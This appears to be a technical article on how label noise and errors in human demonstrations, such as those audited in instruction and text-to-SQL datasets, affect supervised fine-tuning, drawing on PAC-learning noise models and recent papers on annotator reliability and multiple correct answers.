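Kearns's conversion for random noise does not carry over to bounded noise, where the distortion of each average depends on the unknown flip probabilities.

In *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2022) extended the limit to every polynomial-time algorithm, again up to a constant multiple of η. They assumed that learning with errors, a problem from cryptography, is hard. The problem is to distinguish purely random numbers from linear equations about a hidden list of $n$ whole numbers, written in modular arithmetic with a small random error in each. They assumed that no algorithm can do this in subexponential time, such as $2^{n^{0.9}}$. The proof turns the equations into labelled examples with bounded noise, so a fast learner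 with a much lower error would also solve the cryptographic problem.

Learning is harder in the agnostic model. In *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces*, Daniely (2015) showed that, under a hardness assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error noticeably below 50%, even if some halfspace agrees with 99.9% of the labels. The assumption is that it is hard to tell a random set of constraints from a set that some assignment almost completely satisfies. Each constraint fixes whether a group of $K$ binary variables contains an odd or even number of ones. Daniely also proved a version for statistical query algorithms that needs no hardness assumption.

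None of these results depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time, which OpenAI's AI refuted in October 2026. A subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT does not by itself contradict the assumptions they do make. Daniely's assumption rules out only polynomial-time algorithms, and a subexponential algorithm can be much slower than that. The learning with errors assumption does rule out subexponential algorithms, but the direct way to write that problem as a 3-SAT formula uses far more variables than there are hidden numbers. An algorithm that is subexponential in the number of variables can therefore still be exponential in the number of hidden numbers. Whether the ideas behind the refutation could help with learning with errors directly is a separate question.

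The hardness results also concern the worst possible distribution of inputs. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) notes that theorists have found efficient algorithms for both bounded and adversarial noise when the inputs follow a well-behaved distribution, such as a Gaussian. Nobody knows whether real prompts are well-behaved in this sense. The hardness results therefore rule out a fast method that works on every dataset, but they do not predict that fine-tuning will fail on a given one.

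### Malicious and nasty noise

The remaining models allow an adversary to change the inputs as well as the labels. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li analysed a model that Valiant proposed in 1985. Each example is correct with probability 1 − η. Otherwise, an adversary who knows the true rule and has unlimited computing power supplies any input with any label.

Kearns and Li proved that no learner, however much data or computing time it has, can guarantee an error below ε unless the malicious noise rate is below ε/(1 + ε). A simplified version of the argument uses two candidate rules that differ on only one kind of input, which makes up a share ε of natural inputs. If an adversary controls a share η of the data, correct examples of that kind make up a share (1 − η)ε. The adversary uses its whole share for the same inputs with the opposite label. When η = (1 −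 η)ε, or η = ε/(1 + ε), the two labels appear equally often on those inputs, so the data look the same whichever rule is true and the learner can only guess. For 90% accuracy, the malicious noise rate must stay below 9.1%, whereas under random noise the learner could reach the same accuracy with nearly half the labels wrong.

Kearns and Li also studied learners that see only positive examples. For most classes of rules, such learners tolerate an error rate of no more than ε/(1 + ε), where ε is the target error, even when the errors are ordinary random mislabelling. For rules that list required attributes, with $n$ attributes to choose from, the limit is ε/(n − 1), which is 1% for a target error of 10% and 11 attributes. If a small share of the examples are of an unusual kind, a learner cannot tell from positive examples alone whether that kind is rare but acceptable or wrong. Demonstrations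 in SFT resemble positive examples, since developers present all of them as good answers and seldom include answers marked as bad. The parallel is loose, because the theorem allows for worst-case inputs and a language model has knowledge from pretraining. Still, it suggests that a second feedback stage could provide examples of answers to avoid, which more demonstrations would not.

In malicious noise, chance decides which examples the adversary may corrupt, so the rest remain a fair sample. *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 1999) drops this restriction. Its adversary sees the whole correctly labelled dataset and then chooses which examples to replace, up to a share of about η. The adversary could, for instance, remove every correct example on a rare topic.

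Under nasty noise, a learner that always gives the same answer to a given input cannot avoid an error of about 2η. In the running example, the adversary would pick a topic with 1,200 prompts, a fifth of the total, and flip 600 of its labels, leaving 600 "yes" labels and 600 "no" labels. The dataset then looks the same whichever answer is right. A learner that answers "yes" throughout the topic gets about 20% of all prompts wrong if the right answer is "no", and vice versa.

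The nasty adversary's extra freedom matters little for fast algorithms that must work on every input distribution. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, proved that if such an algorithm exists for malicious noise, another exists for nasty noise at the same rate, with almost the same accuracy. When the input distribution is fixed in advance, the difference in how much of each noise fast algorithms can tolerate can be arbitrarily large. They constructed classes of rules for which fast algorithms tolerate, for example, a hundred times as much malicious noise as nasty noise. The construction assumes that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. This assumption is standard in cryptography and differs from the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

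### Answering at random

The limit of 2η holds only if the learner commits to a single answer. Blanc showed that a learner can do better by answering at random with suitable probabilities. When the adversary can change only labels, the best achievable error falls from 2η to η. For nasty noise it falls to 1.5η, or to η if the learner knows the distribution of inputs, and for malicious noise it falls from η/(1 − η) to half that. Blanc's learners need a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension, so they do not have to memorise every input.

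The topic with 600 labels on each side shows why randomness helps. A learner that randomly answers "yes" half the time gets about half of the 1,200 prompts wrong, whichever answer is right. Its overall error is then 10%, whereas always giving the same answer on this topic could raise it to 20%.

With greedy decoding, a language model always gives the same answer to a prompt, while sampling at a temperature of 1 draws an answer at random according to the model's probabilities. The table compares the two methods on the running example, for a model that has learned each topic's label frequencies exactly. In every row, 10% of all labels are wrong.

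| Local noise rate | Share of prompts affected | Wrong answers, greedy decoding | Wrong answers, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| 40% | 25% | 0% | 10% |
| 51% | 19.6% | 19.6% | 10% |
| 60% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 10% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Sampling gives wrong answers at the average noise rate, however the errors are distributed across prompts. For a fixed number of wrong labels, greedy decoding makes the most errors when just over half the labels on each affected prompt are wrong, because the wrong labels then outnumber the correct ones on as many prompts as possible.

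### Local rates and shared causes

For a yes-or-no question, whether more data will help depends on the local error rate, and the average rate sets only a loose limit on the damage. If the model learns the label frequencies exactly, an average of 10% guarantees that greedy decoding is wrong on less than 20% of prompts, but the actual share could be anywhere in that range. What counts as local depends on which prompts the model treats as alike. If the model does not distinguish the affected topic from the others, it will pool their labels, and the correct ones will outnumber the errors.

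A low local error rate does not protect the model if errors depend on one another. Bounded noise assumes that each label flips independently given the input. Suppose instead that one demonstrator labels each topic, with a 10% chance of misunderstanding it and getting every label wrong. Each label still has a 10% chance of being wrong, as it could with independent errors, but on average the model learns the wrong answer for a tenth of the topics. More labels from the same demonstrators would not change that. If three demonstrators who make their mistakes independently each label an equal share of every topic, the chance that most of a topic's labels are wrong falls to 2.8%. With five, it falls to 0.9%.

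The value of correcting a label varies just as much. In the topic with 600 wrong labels out of 1,000, correcting 101 would give the right answer a majority and, under greedy decoding, cut the model's error from 16.7% to zero. The topic where all 600 labels are wrong would need 301 corrections. If the errors were spread evenly, correcting the same number of labels would change none of the model's answers.

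## What errors do human demonstrations contain?

Errors in human demonstrations are rarely independent of each other. Where researchers have looked, errors cluster on particular tasks, subjects and writers, and a single mistake can spoil most of the answers in a task. The overall error rate is much less certain. Among human-written answers, researchers have audited database queries most closely, and found errors in 17% to 63% of them, depending on the dataset and on what they counted as an error. These rates are per answer, not per token. There doesn't seem to be a published error rate for ordinary chat demonstrations.

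### Audits of instruction data

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives the closest look at a commercial chatbot's training data. OpenAI trained a model to write critiques of answers and ran it on a large subset of the ChatGPT training answers that a first contractor had rated "flawless". When the critique pointed to a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique at hand, and in 24% of these cases found the problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly poor rating.

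The gap between the two figures suggests that an unaided second reader misses many errors, and developers rely on the same kind of human checking for demonstrations. But neither figure is an error rate for human demonstrations, because the contractors were rating answers rather than writing them, and the 24% covers only answers that the critic had already flagged. A critique can also mislead the reviewer by describing a problem that isn't there.

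Researchers built Super-NaturalInstructions, an open collection of tasks, by converting existing datasets into instructions and answers. *Donkii* (Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues, 2023) compared the first uploaded version of each task with the version after peer review. Of 1,613 tasks, 455 had at least one changed answer. Three expert annotators examined the changes, and for 17 tasks they all agreed that at least 90% of the changed examples had contained an error. That is about 1% of the tasks, but it counts only clear errors that the reviewers had already found and fixed, so the true share is probably higher.

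There seems to be no published error rate for the demonstrations used to train InstructGPT, or for Dolly or OpenAssistant, two open collections that people wrote specifically as demonstrations. In *Token Cleaning*, Pang, Di and colleagues (2025) knew of no feasible way to estimate the noise rate of token labels. Most of the tokens they call "noisy" are uninformative, such as stock phrases, rather than false.

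### Audits of database queries

Database queries are easier to audit because the auditor can run them. In a text-to-SQL dataset, an annotator reads a question about a database and writes a query in SQL, the standard database language, to retrieve the answer. BIRD is the most widely used of these datasets. Most audits cover its development set of 1,534 questions, which researchers use to test models, not train them. But annotators wrote the queries much as they would write demonstrations. Two annotators worked independently, and then an expert reviewed the result.

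The audits of this set disagree widely:

- *Benchmarking Text-to-Python against Text-to-SQL* (2026) sent disputed cases to experts for double-blind review and made 259 corrections, which is 17% of the set.
- *MCI-SQL* (2026) checked the set by hand and corrected 412 examples, or 27%.
- *SALUS* (2026) verified 298 examples and found 166 wrong. That is not an error rate, because the sample included 109 known errors. But the 132 correct examples must all come from the other part, a random sample of 200, so about 34% of the random sample was wrong.
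- Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found errors in 52.8% of 498 examples from an official subset. An earlier audit of the same subset had found 32.3%.

Jin and colleagues searched more thoroughly than their predecessors. An AI agent ran test queries against each database and wrote a report on each example, two people independently checked every example it flagged, and experts then looked for further cases of the same errors. Jin and colleagues also counted ambiguous questions as errors. *MCI-SQL*, by contrast, left a query unchanged if the corrected version returned the same result. A third of the set is a fair middle estimate, but the figure depends on what counts as an error.

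Spider 2.0-Snow, a newer and harder dataset, went through two rounds of validation before release, which corrected 45% of its examples and then 5%. Jin and colleagues still found errors in 62.8% of the 121 examples with public answers.

Less is known about training sets. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) reported in March that nobody had published a large-scale correction of BIRD's training set, although a partial review had found recurring errors there too. In November, *Know Your Context Bank* (2026) published figures that imply an error rate for one text-to-SQL training pool. Its rules had marked 1,076 of 5,648 randomly sampled entries from the uncleaned pool as defective, or 19%. The rules seem fairly accurate, since experts in a separate audit had corrected the query in 92% of the removed entries they examined.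 But the rules can detect only certain kinds of fault, so the true rate is probably above 19%.

These figures don't apply to all demonstrations, because a query has to be exactly right and many chat requests are easier to satisfy.

### Six kinds of error

The audits and press reports contain examples of six kinds of error:

- A slip is a mistake by someone who knows better. Two BIRD questions define an abnormal laboratory value as below 6.0 or above 8.5. One query follows the definition, but the other also includes values of exactly 6.0 and 8.5, as *Know Your Context Bank* points out.
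- A misread instruction leads to a good answer to the wrong question. One task in Super-NaturalInstructions asks whether two sentences are paraphrases. Its answer is "Yes" for a sentence about a 3-point rise in the S&P 500 and another about a 6-point rise in the Nasdaq, because somebody had reversed the labels.
- An omission leaves out part of a correct answer. One BIRD question asks for the account numbers of all clients who meet a condition. The query returns only one account, though several qualify.
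- A gap in knowledge affects subjects that the writer doesn't know well. A question about enrolment in grades 1 to 12 came with a note equating those grades with "K-12", so the query also counted kindergarten.
- A shared misconception is a false belief that many writers hold. In Spider 2.0-Snow, an annotator gave a map function the latitude first, but the function expects the longitude first. People usually state latitude first, so other writers could easily make the same mistake, though Jin and colleagues present only this one case.
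- A shortcut saves the writer time or effort. Contributors to a Scale AI project that trained Google's models submitted gibberish, incorrect information and text from GPT models in 2023 and 2024, according to Futurism, which was summarising internal documents obtained by the magazine *Inc.* It gave no rate.

Misreading the question may be the most common of these errors in BIRD. *MCI-SQL* found that the most common fault in queries was logic that did not match the question. But an auditor sees only the finished query and has to guess the cause. The annotator may have read the question hastily or not known how to write the correct query.

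### Errors that depend on the prompt

The best-known evidence that human errors depend on the input comes from images. In 2022, Jiaheng Wei and colleagues collected new human labels for two standard image datasets and showed that the errors depended on the individual image, not only on its true class. For example, people mislabel an unclear picture of a cat more often than a clear one.

Text data shows a similar pattern. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* cites an analysis of BIRD's financial questions in which the share of faulty examples ranged from 15% to 49% between databases. Some of this variation could be chance, and the count includes ambiguous questions as well as wrong queries. Even so, a rate of 49% in one database is close to the point where a wrong answer can be the majority answer.

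Gaps in knowledge make this kind of variation almost inevitable. McAleese and colleagues hired contractors to review code who had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review, yet sometimes lacked knowledge a task required, such as how a particular software library works. Fortune (2023) reported that Google's contractors had to assess answers about anything from medication doses to state laws without specific expertise, sometimes in as little as three minutes. A writer in that position will probably do well on everyday questions and badly on specialised ones.

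A misread instruction can produce errors that are completely dependent on one another. If someone reverses the labels when setting up a task, every example in it contains the same mistake. Weber-Genzel and colleagues found that in datasets converted from older ones, errors often affect a large proportion of a task's examples. When that happens, the right answer is no longer the more common one.

Omissions depend on the prompt in a different way, because a writer can only leave out what the prompt calls for. The query that returns one account would have been correct if only one account had qualified, but several did. The partial review of BIRD's training set also listed mishandled ties as one of its three main types of error. If most writers habitually return only one result, incomplete answers will outnumber complete ones on questions with ties.

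Slips come closest to random noise, because a writer who confuses "below" with "at or below" on one question will often get the next one right. Even slips are unlikely to occur at a uniform rate, since writers have more chances to make them in a long query than in a short one.

### Errors that writers share

Several demonstrators can correct one another only if they make their mistakes independently. Mistakes from shared misconceptions are not independent, but no audit seems to have measured how often demonstrators hold the same false belief. There is more evidence about writers who copy from the same language model.

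Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed researchers about online workers paid to write text. Of 100 respondents who had run such studies, 44 had noticed answers written by a language model. Among those with over five years' experience, 60% had, which suggests that less experienced researchers overlook some cases. These figures count researchers who had noticed at least one case, so they don't measure the share of answers written by a model. Fourteen of the 44 had noticed that different workers' answers were very similar, as one would expect if the workers used the same few models.

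To estimate how much crowd workers use language models, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) trained a classifier to tell human summaries of medical abstracts from synthetic ones. It then applied the classifier to summaries by online workers and concluded that much of their text was machine-generated. Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that 30–40% of crowd workers relied on language models to write text, and a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on one platform admitted using them to answer open-ended questions. In the experiments in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), strict countermeasures cut use by nearly half.

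A copied answer can still be correct. In those same experiments, workers who were told not to use language models wrote worse summaries. Copying may therefore lower the average error rate while making the remaining errors more alike. If the language model gets a yes-or-no question wrong, 35% of writers copy its answer, and the others are independently wrong 10% of the time, then about 42% of the demonstrations for that question are wrong, compared with 10% if nobody copied. If more than about 44% of writers copy, most of the demonstrations are wrong.

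The practice continues among contractors who work on current models. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that companies working for OpenAI had dismissed several of them for it. Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, admitted to sometimes choosing answers at random and sometimes deliberately choosing the worst. Choosing at random produces something like random noise, while deliberately choosing the worst answer is literally adversarial. Most of this work was rating answers, though, and Cox gives no figures for how common either habit is.

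### Modelling differences between annotators

Some annotators are simply more reliable than others, and a developer who knows which annotator supplied each label can use that information. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, built a training method on this idea. For a question $x$ with $K$ possible answers, they assume that annotator $i$ gives the label $y$ with probability

$$P(y \mid x, i) = \beta_i\,P_\theta(y \mid x) + \frac{1-\beta_i}{K},$$

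where $P_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model itself gives to $y$, and $\beta_i$ is the annotator's expertise, between 0 and 1. An annotator with an expertise of 1 follows the model's probabilities, and one with an expertise of 0 guesses. Nobody tells the method how reliable the annotators are. Training minimises minus the logarithm of this mixture and adjusts the expertise values together with the model's parameters, so annotators whose labels fit what the model has learned gain influence and the others lose it.

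In the earlier example, ordinary log loss pushed the model towards the improbable answer "Lyon" with a strength of 0.99. Under REALM, with four possible answers, the push is about 0.26 if the annotator's expertise is 0.9, and 0.004 if it is 0.1. The model can therefore still learn something new from a reliable annotator but is barely affected by an unreliable one.

Ghiasvand and colleagues tested REALM on four datasets with real human labels. In one, 4,048 online workers had judged whether Wikipedia comments were personal attacks. Their agreement with the reference labels ranged from 9% to 100%. Random guessing would give about 50%, so a worker at 9% had either reversed the labels or judged too few comments for the figure to be reliable. The researchers trained on labels from the 150 workers with the lowest agreement and the 150 with the highest, using one label per comment. A model with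 250 million parameters reached 92.4% accuracy with REALM and 84.7% with ordinary SFT. The same model reached 96.3% when trained on the reference labels.

Choosing the best and worst workers exaggerates the differences in quality that REALM uses. On the three datasets with these mixed groups, REALM beat every alternative in all 12 comparisons, and its average lead over the strongest alternative was 2.9 percentage points. On the fourth dataset, where trained raters of similar quality had labelled emotions, REALM made almost no difference.

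Their simulations also test the theory of random errors with more than two labels, and the results fit the majority argument. Three simulated annotators gave the right answer 90%, 10% and 10% of the time, so about 63% of all labels were wrong. On questions with two options, the wrong answer had a majority, and ordinary SFT reduced a 780-million-parameter model's accuracy to 26%, well below chance. On one set of questions with four options, the errors were split among three wrong answers, so the right answer was still the most common, at 37% against 21% for each wrong one. Accuracy there was 61%, compared with 72% after training on clean labels.

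REALM reached 76% and 70% on the same two sets. The first result is surprising because the labels alone better fit the opposite conclusion, that the two bad annotators are right and the good one is guessing. The model's knowledge from pretraining probably kept it from reaching that conclusion.

In its basic form, REALM gives each annotator a single expertise value. A multi-task version learns a separate value for each task, so it can represent someone who knows chemistry but not law if the questions are already sorted by subject. It can't represent differences in an annotator's reliability within a task. REALM also wouldn't help much against a misconception that all the annotators share, since no annotator's labels would stand out. It needs a fixed list of possible answers, which rules out most demonstrations, and Ghiasvand and colleagues tested it only on models with up to 780 million parameters.

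### Errors and legitimate disagreement

Some apparent errors are valid answers that the auditor would have written differently. In *Benchmarking Text-to-Python against Text-to-SQL*, experts corrected 259 disputed annotations and confirmed another 82 as valid, so nearly a quarter of the disputed answers were right. Automatic checks can be wrong much more often. *Know Your Context Bank* considered deleting every BIRD entry that seemed to conflict with another. This would have removed 152 entries from the development set, but for 94% of them the other entry answered a different question.

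Even experts find it hard to tell errors from legitimate differences of opinion. The annotators who worked with Weber-Genzel and colleagues sometimes missed crucial details, changed their judgments in discussion, or disagreed substantially about what counted as an error. Similarly, in the REALM experiments, a worker who disagrees with the reference label about whether a comment is toxic may be careless or may have a different view of what is offensive.

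A reasonable test counts an answer as an error only if it is wrong on every sensible reading of the prompt. Some of the faults that Jin and colleagues counted lie in the question, and two different queries may both be acceptable answers to it. Treating such differences as label noise would overstate the error rate and could lead a developer to delete good demonstrations.

### The nearest noise models

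The table matches each kind of error to the noise model that fits it best. Shortcuts have two rows because copying and guessing produce different patterns. "Adversarial" means that the errors can fall in the most damaging places, not that anybody intends harm.

| Kind of error | Nearest noise model | Assumption of random noise that it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Slips | Random noise | Equal error rates on all prompts, though only mildly |
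| Misread instructions | Adversarial noise, if the mistake affects a whole task | Independence between examples |
| Omissions | Class-conditional noise | Equal error rates on all prompts, since only some prompts need the missing part |
| Gaps in knowledge | Bounded noise, as long as most writers know the answer | Equal error rates on all prompts |
| Shared misconceptions | Adversarial noise | Independence between writers, and often the right answer's majority |
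| Copying from a language model | Adversarial noise, where the model is wrong | Independence between writers |
| Guessing to save time | Random noise with a separate rate for each writer | Equal error rates on all examples, since careless writers have more errors |

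## What counts as a wrong label when many answers are right?

When a prompt has several correct answers, a demonstration is wrong only if its answer is not one of them. For the prompt "Name a prime number below 10", the correct answers are 2, 3, 5 and 7, so 9 is wrong. In this section, the noise rate is the share of demonstrations that are wrong in this sense.

Disagreement with the demonstrations therefore no longer measures error. If demonstrators spread their answers evenly over the four primes, a model that always answers 7 is always right, yet it disagrees with three quarters of the demonstrations. Its log loss is infinite because it gives the other three primes zero probability. As in the Paris example, log loss is lowest when the model matches the demonstrators' frequencies, even though the choice among the primes doesn't matter.

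Having several correct answers also weakens the majority argument. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a prompt has at most ℓ correct answers, the most common answer is guaranteed to be correct only if fewer than 1/(ℓ + 1) of the demonstrations are wrong. This limit is the familiar one half with one correct answer, but falls to 20% with four. If 21% of demonstrators write 9 and the rest divide evenly among the four one-digit primes, each prime gets 19.75%, and greedy decoding answers 9 every time. The limit is this low only when the wrong demonstrations all give the same answer. When their answers vary, more of them can be wrong before the most common answer is. In longer texts, correct answers that begin with the same words also combine their probability over the first few tokens, which makes them more likely to beat a common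 error.

### A simple rule and a complicated demonstrator

A grader can often judge an answer by a fairly simple rule, but it is very hard to predict how a particular person will write a correct answer. Joshi and colleagues build their theory on this difference. A correct solution to an olympiad problem can be written in an enormous number of ways, varying even in word choice and punctuation, and any of them earns full marks.

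The standard guarantee for log loss requires a model of the demonstrator. Suppose the demonstrator always answers correctly, and the learner has a list of $|\Pi|$ candidate descriptions of how the demonstrator chooses answers, one of which is exact. After $m$ demonstrations, the candidate with the lowest log loss has an error of at most

$$\frac{6\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{m}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million candidates, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.02, the bound is about 1.1%. But a list that contains the exact habits of a human writer would have to be vastly longer.

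Copying the demonstrator can be impossible even when answering well is trivial. If every answer to every question is correct, a learner needs no data to always answer correctly, but it still cannot predict which answers the demonstrator would choose for questions outside the training set.

Joshi and colleagues instead assume a list of candidate rules for which answers are correct, and let the demonstrator choose among correct answers in any way. Under this assumption, training with log loss can fail even when every demonstration is correct. Their simplest example has two possible answers to every prompt, which we can think of as a length in metres and the same length in feet. A strict rule allows only metres, and a lenient rule allows both. The strict rule is the true one, so every demonstration is in metres.

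The learner picks a model with the lowest log loss from all those that follow one of the two rules. That model answers in metres on the training prompts. The loss doesn't constrain its answers to other prompts, and the lenient rule is still consistent with the training data, so a model that answers in metres on the training prompts and in feet everywhere else has the lowest possible loss. If the training data cover 1% of users' prompts, that model can be wrong 99% of the time.

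A neural network would probably not do this, because training it to answer in metres on some prompts makes metres more probable on similar prompts. Log loss alone does not require this generalisation, so the example shows that it comes from the network.

The failure can also arise when the learner has too few models to choose from. Joshi and colleagues prove this for models that spread probability evenly over all the answers a rule allows. Suppose a prompt has 20 possible answers. The true rule allows 11 of them, a false rule allows 10, and only one answer fits both rules. A demonstrator who always gives that shared answer is always correct. The model based on the true rule gives it a probability of 1/11, and the model based on the false rule gives it 1/10. Minimizing log loss therefore selects the false rule, however many demonstrations there are, and the resulting model is right only 10%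 of the time.

### A learner that hedges between rules

The alternative learner in the same paper gives every candidate rule a weight, starting at 1. For each training prompt it goes through four steps:

1. It adds up, for each possible answer, the weights of the rules that allow it, and gives the answer with the highest total.
2. It sees a correct demonstration, which may differ from its own answer. Nobody tells it whether its own answer was correct.
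3. It sets the weight of every rule that forbids the demonstrated answer to zero.
4. It doubles the weight of every remaining rule that forbids its own answer.

The last step doubles the weight of those rules because one of them may be the true one. If so, the learner has just made a mistake, and the extra weight makes the learner more likely to satisfy that rule next time.

A short argument limits the number of mistakes. The learner's own answer had at least as much weight behind it as the demonstrated one. The rules that allow only the learner's answer therefore weigh at least as much as those that allow only the demonstrated answer. The learner removes the former and doubles the latter, so the total weight never rises above its starting value, the number of rules $|\mathcal{R}|$. The true rule always survives, and its weight doubles with every mistake. After $M$ mistakes its weight is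 $2^M$, so

$$2^M \leq |\mathcal{R}|, \qquad\text{or}\qquad M \leq \log_2|\mathcal{R}|.$$

With a million candidate rules, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes. Without the doubling, a learner that takes a plain vote among the surviving rules can make nearly half a million. In the example with metres and feet, both rules allow metres and only one allows feet, so the learner answers in metres from the start. In the example with 20 answers, it gives the shared answer.

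A version of the learner with gentler updates also tolerates wrong demonstrations, but it is only guaranteed to do almost as well as the demonstrator. If demonstrators get 10% of prompts wrong, the learner may too. The learner is also not a practical replacement for SFT, because a direct implementation stores a weight for every rule, and the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of parameters in the model that represents them. Joshi and colleagues leave open how a developer could approximate the method and how much a model's pretraining would help.

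### What a check can settle

Hanneke and colleagues compare what a learner can achieve with three kinds of feedback. For each training prompt, the learner may see all the correct answers, propose one answer and find out whether it is correct, or see one correct answer chosen by a demonstrator. The table gives their results when each prompt has $k$ possible answers, at most ℓ of them correct. The data requirements assume noise-free feedback and a target error of ε, and they omit constants, logarithms and the complexity of the class of rules.

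| Feedback on each prompt | Examples that suffice | If a class is learnable without noise, is it learnable with noise? |
|---|---|---|
| All correct answers | 1/ε | Yes |
| A check of one proposed answer | $k$/ε | Yes |
| One demonstrated answer | 1/ε^ℓ, if the class is learnable at all | Not always |

With three correct answers per prompt, halving the error can take eight times as many demonstrations, but only twice as many complete sets or checks. These figures are for the hardest classes, and others are much easier. The factor $k$ for checks comes from the learner in the proof proposing answers at random. That factor would be far too large for whole texts, because there are astronomically many possible texts, but a language model that has already learned to write plausible answers does not have to guess this way.

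Complete sets and checks make exactly the same classes learnable when the number of possible answers is finite. Demonstrations can fail on a class that a single check would settle. To picture Hanneke and colleagues' example, imagine a programming assistant with three ways to solve any task: call a library function (answer 1) or write one of two routines (answers 2 and 3). There are two possibilities:

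- The library function is available and solves every task. Only one of the two routines works on each task, and which one varies unpredictably, so the correct set is {1, 2} or {1, 3}.
- The library function is missing, and both routines work on every task. The correct set is always {2, 3}.

With checks, the learner tries the library function once. If the function works, the learner always uses it, and otherwise it always writes routine 2. In either case, the learner makes no further mistakes.

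Suppose the learner sees only demonstrations, all written by a programmer who never calls the library. If the function is available, only one of the two routines works, and the programmer writes that one. If it is missing, both work, and the programmer may happen to choose between them in the same unpredictable pattern. The demonstrations would then be identical whether or not the function is available.

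Suppose the function has a one-in-three chance of being missing, so calling it on a new task fails with probability 1/3. Routine 2 fails only if the function is available and the task needs routine 3, which has a probability of 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. Routine 3 fails with the same probability. Every choice is therefore wrong a third of the time, and further demonstrations help only with the tasks they cover.

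This is consistent with Joshi and colleagues' guarantee, which applies to finite lists of rules. Here each task adds an unpredictable choice, which doubles the number of rules. The logarithm of that number grows in proportion to the number of tasks, so their learner, too, might need examples from most of the tasks before it did well.

If a demonstrator shows only answers that several candidate rules allow, the learner cannot tell those rules apart and needs an answer that satisfies all of them. Hanneke and colleagues prove that, in general, clean demonstrations are enough exactly when a learner given complete sets of correct answers could learn every rule formed by the overlap of up to ℓ + 1 candidates. In the programming example, the overlap is the one routine that works in both situations, and nobody can predict which routine that is on a new task.

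### Why noise is worse for demonstrations

Hanneke and colleagues also study noise in the agnostic sense, where no candidate rule has to fit every example. Their hardest case has one prompt with three possible answers, and the candidate rules allow {1, 2}, {1, 3} or {2, 3}. Without noise, the learner can repeat any demonstrated answer and always be right.

Now suppose that {2, 3} is the correct set two thirds of the time, and that only answer 1 is correct the rest of the time, perhaps because some users mean something different by the same words. Demonstrators choose at random among the correct answers each time. Answer 1 appears in a third of the demonstrations, and answers 2 and 3 split the other two thirds equally, so all three answers are equally frequent. The frequencies would be the same if the usual set were {1, 2} or {1, 3} and only the remaining answer were correct the rest of the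 time.

A learner that knew the usual set would choose an answer from it and be wrong a third of the time. The remaining answer is wrong two thirds of the time, but the demonstrations give no clue which answer that is. Any learner must give at least one of the three answers with a probability of 1/3 or more. If that is the answer to avoid, the learner's error is at least

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3}+\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{3}=\tfrac{4}{9},$$

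which is 1/9 above the best rule's error of 1/3. A million demonstrations would not help, since all three answers would still be equally common. Repeated checks would, because the answer to avoid fails twice as often as the others. The argument adapts one that Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David (2026), in *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, developed for learners that receive examples one at a time.

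Ordinary mistakes could produce the same data. If the correct set is always {2, 3} but a third of demonstrators wrongly write 1, all three answers are again equally common. This noise rate is exactly the limit, 1/(ℓ + 1), for ℓ = 2 correct answers.

Demonstrations are vulnerable to noise because they record how often people choose an answer, which can differ from how often it is correct. When a demonstration gives the answer 2, the set of correct answers may also include 3 or may contain only 2. Without noise, this ambiguity does no harm in the one-prompt case, since 2 is correct either way. With noise, the learner has to know how often each answer is correct, and only complete sets of correct answers or correctness checks measure that directly.

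Some classes of candidate rules avoid the problem. One requirement is that whenever a rule in the class allows only one answer to a prompt, every rule that allows several answers to that prompt must also allow that answer. The learner can then stick to such answers, which are correct under every rule that allows more than one.

### Worst cases and ordinary data

These theorems show that correct demonstrations are not always enough, but they do not show that SFT fails on typical data. The programmer in the example never calls the library. A dataset written by many programmers would probably contain a few such calls, and a single one would prove the function is available. The failure with noisy demonstrations likewise depends on an exact balance between the three answers.

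The theorems also don't account for pretraining. They assume a learner that starts with a class of rules, none favoured over the others, while a pretrained model may have been trained on the library's documentation. That training could help the model resolve an ambiguity in the demonstrations, or lead it to the wrong answer if the documentation is out of date. For essays or long programs, there are also too many correct answers for a bound of 1/ε^ℓ to be useful in practice.

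### Correct demonstrations beyond the model's knowledge

Pretraining can also make a correct demonstration harmful. Several researchers had suggested that training a model to state facts it doesn't know teaches it to make facts up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on PaLM 2-S, a Google model, with factual questions such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer in 170 attempts across ten prompts. They then varied the share of unknown facts in training sets of a fixed size, in which all the answers were correct.

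The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on separate development questions peaked, after five to ten passes through the data, the unknown facts did almost no harm. After 50 passes the model had memorised them, and it did worse on test questions about other facts. Gekhman and colleagues summarised the pattern in a formula:

$$\text{test accuracy (\%)} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u,$$

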